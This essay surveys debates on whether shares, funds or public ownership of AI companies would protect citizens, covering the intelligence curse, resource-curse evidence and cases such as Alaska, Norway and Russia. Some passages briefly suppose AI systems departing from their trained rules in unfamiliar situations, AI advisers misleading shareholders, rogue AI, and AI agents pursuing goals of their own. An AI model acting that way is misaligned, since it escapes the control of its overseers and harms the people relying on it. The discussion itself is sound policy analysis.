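Some critics think human owners would lose out even if they began with all the capital and nobody took it from them. They point to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the productive property before the industrial revolution and also controlled politics. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who understood them better than the landowners did. Similarly, today's owners might miss the new forms of capital that AI creates. They might also fail to collect everything their AI systems earn, because they could not tell how much each new venture was worth. If the original owners lost 1% of their remaining share to newcomers in every round of growth, they would be down to half after 69 rounds, and fast growth would make the rounds short.

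The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that independent AI systems can own the wealth that leaves citizens' ownership and that none of it returns. If the law and the design of AI systems prevented them from keeping property, the new owners would be other people. Citizens could also become much richer while their share of the economy shrank. The argument is more convincing about control. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers that thought faster than any person would widen that gap.

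A related dispute is whether shares would give their owners any influence over an AI's values. Sceptics think that people who imagine shareholders dividing up the wealth of the future, perhaps even whole galaxies, are assuming that the AI will do what shareholders want. Executives and engineers write the rules for its behaviour and train it to follow them, and most shareholders would have no way to intervene if AI advanced rapidly. Property rights would then last only as long as those insiders, or the AI itself, chose to respect them.

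Defenders reply that a chief executive could not easily rewrite the rules for personal gain, because the staff who train the model would have to cooperate, and other executives, investors and the government would object. They add that an AI that served its users and obeyed the law would leave existing property in place, and so would politicians and businesspeople who are rich under the present system. Sceptics answer that a whole company could favour itself at everyone else's expense, and that training a model on written rules does not guarantee that it will follow them in situations unlike its training. Even on the defenders' account, shareholders' votes do little to protect their wealth, which they keep because the AI obeys the law.

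### Wider ownership or public control

Bostrom nevertheless thinks that shareholding is one of the better options. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more listed companies would develop artificial general intelligence, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. He expects established property law to hold up better than an institution invented for the purpose. Powerful people in many countries would also own shares, which would give them a reason to resist anyone who tried to seize the company. The host government could still regulate the company and block unsafe products.

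He compares this with a nationalised American project. The Gini coefficient of share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and foreigners had none, the figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. So shareholding, though very unequal, could still be more equal than nationalisation by one rich country.

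The comparison is fair for income but weaker for influence, where it holds only if votes are proportional to shares. Bostrom allows for classes of stock with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share, and today's companies have moved even further from proportional voting. His model is also some way from a property-owning democracy, because people would have to buy their stakes. He wants governments to promise not to nationalise AI companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. This would reassure investors but could rule out the transfers that would give shares to people who cannot afford them.

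Furendal separates the case for collective ownership into arguments from justice and arguments from democracy. People whose data trained the models may deserve part of the profits, but licensing payments or taxes could meet some of those claims while the companies stayed private. He finds collective ownership most compelling where private AI could concentrate enough economic and political power to threaten just and democratic institutions. He considers options ranging from prizes for freely available models to citizens' funds and nationalisation. A fund that holds non-voting shares can pay people a lot of money but does little to reduce concentrated power.

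The main dispute over Sanders's plan for 50% public ownership is also about whether ownership brings control. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* recounts that Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella praised the plan and called for nationalising AI companies. Cecilia Rikap objected that ownership is not control, and that American ownership would be unfair to people elsewhere whose data also went into the models. She wants international democratic control through new public institutions. Bostrom shares her worry about excluding the rest of the world but would address it by selling shares more widely.

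Anthropic's rules support Rikap's first point. A government that held every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general votes, and the founders could outvote it on every director the trust does not choose. The equal board representation that Sanders demands would therefore give the public more control than the shares would.

Board seats would still leave the decisions to whoever appointed the directors. The *Jacobin* article opposes leaving AI to elected officials and would start from the people AI affects most, including workers whose jobs are at risk. It notes that Donald Trump has also argued for a large government stake in AI companies. Furendal argues more generally that where a state is not under democratic control, a small political elite can abuse "collective" ownership for its own ends.

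## Whether states would protect citizens' property: the intelligence curse

Every plan to give citizens a stake in AI relies on a state to enforce it. Someone whose dividend does not arrive has to go to court, and winning helps only if officials then make the company pay. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think modern states look after ordinary people largely because they need those people's work and taxes. If governments got their income from AI instead, they might have little reason to make sure small shareholders were paid.

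### How the curse would work

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why states and companies spend money on people. People bring in revenue, through taxes and the profits they make for employers, and they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes on work collects more when its citizens are productive, so it has a reason to build schools and roads and run honest courts. Companies compete for workers with scarce skills, and some in Silicon Valley have even done their employees' laundry.

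Once AI does the work, educating someone no longer produces tax revenue or profit. Companies stop hiring, and governments get their revenue by taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Governments then have a reason to cut public services, especially if rival states are spending that money on more AI instead. People who have lost their wages also lose most of their power to object, since they can no longer strike or take their skills elsewhere.

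Drago and Laine model this on the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people. Many such countries are poorer and worse governed than their resource wealth would suggest, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil states still have reasons to invest in their people. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to prepare its people for other work, and an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army. In *The Intelligence Curse* they suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

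Drago and Laine list courts that protect property rights among the things that states provide because they need productive citizens. If they are right, the enforcement of property rights would decay along with the schools, and citizens would lose the independence from public authorities that Meade expected property to give them. A government could undermine citizens' property without openly confiscating it, by taxing small holdings heavily, letting companies sell cheap new shares to insiders, or leaving the courts so slow that nobody could enforce a claim.

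Small owners would have some protection as long as rich owners also wanted property law enforced. A court that enforces a billionaire's shares can enforce a pensioner's at little extra cost, and seizing ordinary shares might frighten investors whom the state still needed. Universal basic capital that people are not allowed to sell is less protected, because those accounts would be a separate legal category that a government could cut without touching anyone else's property.

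### Drago and Laine's remedies

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute wealth after the fact. They cite the history *The Great Leveler*, which found that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and rarely deliberate political choice. They still want governments to prepare a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, or a sovereign wealth fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and must pay citizens a set percentage. But they think institutions alone would be unstable, because the incentive to abandon them would remain.

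They therefore propose to "avert, diffuse and democratise". Averting means building defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, so that governments have less reason to put AI under central control. Diffusing means favouring AI tools that make people more productive over systems that replace them. Later, each person would earn an income from AI agents closely fitted to their own knowledge and judgement. The state would tax that income and so would still depend on its citizens. AI systems could not own assets or shares. Democratising covers campaign finance and anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to keep up with a government using AI.

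This programme resembles a property-owning democracy, but people would acquire their AI assets through their own work and businesses while they still had bargaining power, instead of waiting for the state to distribute them. That makes it more robust if people have enough time to acquire those assets. Drago and Laine admit that tools for augmenting people are not a permanent fix, and anyone who had not become an owner before their work lost its value would still need a grant.

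### Losing influence without a hostile government

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose control even if nobody in power turns against them. It distinguishes deliberate controls, such as voting, from the influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. States need people to pay taxes, staff the security forces and interpret the law. Security forces drawn from the population can refuse to fire on it, and officials sometimes bend the law. Competition between states and the promise of cheaper administration would push governments to automate all three functions, and AI surveillance could also stop protests before they grew.

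In the milder version of this future, people stay rich through capital ownership or UBI but steadily lose influence over the economy and the state. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to work out what to legislate and even what the law is. Shareholders who cannot follow company law without an AI adviser would struggle to tell whether a company has cheated them, or whether the adviser is right.

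The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reached a similar conclusion the same month in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that elites who no longer depended on other people would have no incentive to support UBI or public education, though he presents this as an unlikely extreme. He adds that a few dominant AI companies could punish a whole country by withdrawing their services, much like a general strike, a power that workers themselves would have lost.

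### The record of oil states

The Democratic Republic of Congo is one of the weaker cases behind the analogy. Drago and Laine point out that it has more than $24 trillion of minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are untapped, so they have not freed any government from needing taxes, and the World Bank, in the passage that Drago and Laine quote, attributes the country's crisis to war, instability and authoritarian rule.

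Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a more useful comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, have had long-ruling autocrats, and received slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to buy support with welfare.

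A ruler who does not need people's taxes may still look after them if he fears them. Drago and Laine are not much reassured by this, because a ruler can withdraw such concessions when the danger passes, and they expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt much harder.

Most statistical studies of this pattern across countries test whether oil prevents democracy. The first large one, Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that exported more oil relative to their economies were less democratic, including outside the Middle East, even after Ross accounted for income and other differences. He found tentative support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens demands for representation; it pays for security forces; and it can leave people outside the industrial and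 service jobs in which they would learn to organise. Full automation would leave everyone without such jobs.

Countries with oil might be undemocratic for reasons other than oil, such as their history, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight became less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic.

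Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers. Many oil states also grew more democratic after 1980, which had looked like evidence against a curse, but countries without oil did so to a much greater extent.

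The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An extra $2,618 of yearly oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. In his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross considered the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Andersen and Ross report that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democracies. These findings are more reassuring about AI in the United States than in China. But oil never replaced soldiers or civil servants, so the comparison may understate what AI could do to a democracy.

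Andersen and Ross think the timing of the curse is explained by governments taking over the oil. Until the 1960s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit. After a wave of nationalisations and new contracts, the governments' share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If AI worked the same way, a state fund that owned half of the AI companies could cause the danger it was meant to prevent, because it would give the government a huge income that did not depend on taxing anyone. If citizens owned the shares instead, the government would still depend on taxing them. The parallel is loose, because the early oil profits went to foreigners and not to local citizens, and Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause.

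### Alaska, Norway and Russia

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a state fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the dividend to $1,022 per resident, about half of what the usual formula would have given. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend was ordinary spending, which the legislature had to approve every year and the governor could veto. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature has generally approved less than the formula would give.

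Alaska has no state income tax, and cutting the payment to every resident, rich or poor, by about $1,000 proved easier than introducing one, probably because people had not yet received the money. The fund's principal, which Alaska's constitution protects, remained safe. A government in financial difficulty may therefore cut a payment from a public fund before it taxes what people already own. Alaska is weaker evidence about the curse itself, because its government was short of money, answered to voters and governed people who mostly had jobs.

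According to Drago and Laine, Norway's fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Norwegians own no shares in it that they could sell. The government aims to spend about 3% of it in an average year, roughly $9,000 per person, to help pay for public services. Drago and Laine credit good government for this success and quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, little corruption and a working legal system when it discovered oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

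Even so, oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the state still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Nobody knows how it would treat them if it stopped needing them. The fund also invests only abroad, so its claims depend on foreign governments that do not rely on Norwegians' work or votes. Countries that bought shares in American AI companies would be in the same position.

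Russia came closest to Meade's magic wand. From October 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices rose about 25-fold that year. Many people sold their vouchers for cash or gave them to investment funds that later collapsed. Workers and managers could buy majority stakes in their own companies on easy terms, and managers often ended up in control. In 1995 the government also let a few bankers acquire large stakes in oil and metals companies in return for loans that it never repaid, so the vouchers only partly caused the concentration of ownership that followed.

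A ban on selling shares would have kept them in more hands, but it would not have stopped managers from stripping a company's assets or diluting outside shareholders. Large owners were not safe for long either. Drago and Laine describe how the new oligarchs and President Boris Yeltsin came to depend on each other, and how Vladimir Putin later freed himself from the oligarchs' influence. In 2003 the police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, and the state later broke up his oil company, Yukos, over tax claims. The Russian state of the 1990s was too weak to protect small owners, whereas a state with transformative AI would be strong enough to protect them but might choose not to.

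### Votes in place of work

Rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value. Trammell and Ho mention the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, and they see nothing that would necessarily end this support. They attribute it to mutual enforcement among taxpayers. A rich person who evades taxes faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and they keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped.

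The elderly are good evidence that people can keep an income after they stop being useful to employers. But pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old too. In a fully automated economy, people who had never had a job could still vote, but they would have no work history and there would be no workers to support them. Pensions are therefore better evidence that voting protects people's income than that ownership does.

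In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that mass unemployment would create a majority in favour of redistribution, and that politicians who need a majority to stay in office would provide it. Even if one private company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could regulate it or take it over. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who foresaw real dangers in industrial capitalism but not the welfare states with which democracies responded. Trammell and Ho point to a weakness in this comparison, which is that democracy and welfare may have grown after the industrial revolution partly because employers needed literate workers, who lived close together in cities and could strike.

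Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states. As the economist Hazem Beblawi defines it, a rentier state lives on money from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. The typical example is a Gulf monarchy that owns its oil and sells it to foreigners. A democracy that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. Redistribution would increase the number of owners. Goldstein and Salib conclude that it matters little whether the state taxes capital or labour.

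Whether people's bargaining power comes from labour or capital may make a large difference in a conflict with the state. A government that jails striking engineers still does not have their work, but it can seize a data centre and, if AI can run the machines, keep it operating without the owner. Capital gives people the bargaining power of labour only if they can withhold it, and owning shares does not let them do that.

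Trammell and Ho's most radical option is meant to close this gap. They rank schemes by how much control citizens would have over capital, from philanthropy at the bottom, through UBI and UBC, to "UBC + kill switches" at the top. Under this scheme, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device that could redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then switch off capital as they can now withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly.

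Its power would also fade unless new machines had switches too. Suppose citizens could switch off 20% of a country's machines. If half of those citizens joined a strike, output would fall by about 10%, or by more if the machines included bottlenecks such as power stations. But if the stock of machines grew by 30% a year and none of the new ones had switches, citizens could switch off only about 5% of it after five years. The government could also try to disable the switches, or arrest people until they gave up the codes.

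These arguments raise the question of whether governments would still have reason to fear their citizens. Goldstein and Salib draw on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites who fear a revolution offer to share their wealth, but the poor do not believe that elites will keep the offer once the danger passes. Democracy makes the promise credible by letting voters set the taxes. If revolt became impossible, elites would have less reason to keep the bargain. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology might also give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, and that AI agents with goals of their own might want redistribution too. But Drago and Laine want defences against such weapons, because they expect a catastrophe to lead governments to centralise power.

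On balance, widespread ownership could help with the intelligence curse, but it depends more on the curse being solved in some other way. While voters control the government, they can defend a UBI about as well as they can defend shares. If they lose control completely, the state can take their shares as well as stop their payments. Ownership matters most between these two cases, when a government still obeys the law but is looking for easy cuts. Shares in citizens' own names are then harder to take away than a payment from a public fund, and they keep more of the income from AI out of the government's budget until it raises taxes. They would protect people best if they were ordinary shares with the same legal status as those of the rich, and if people received them while employers and governments still needed their work.
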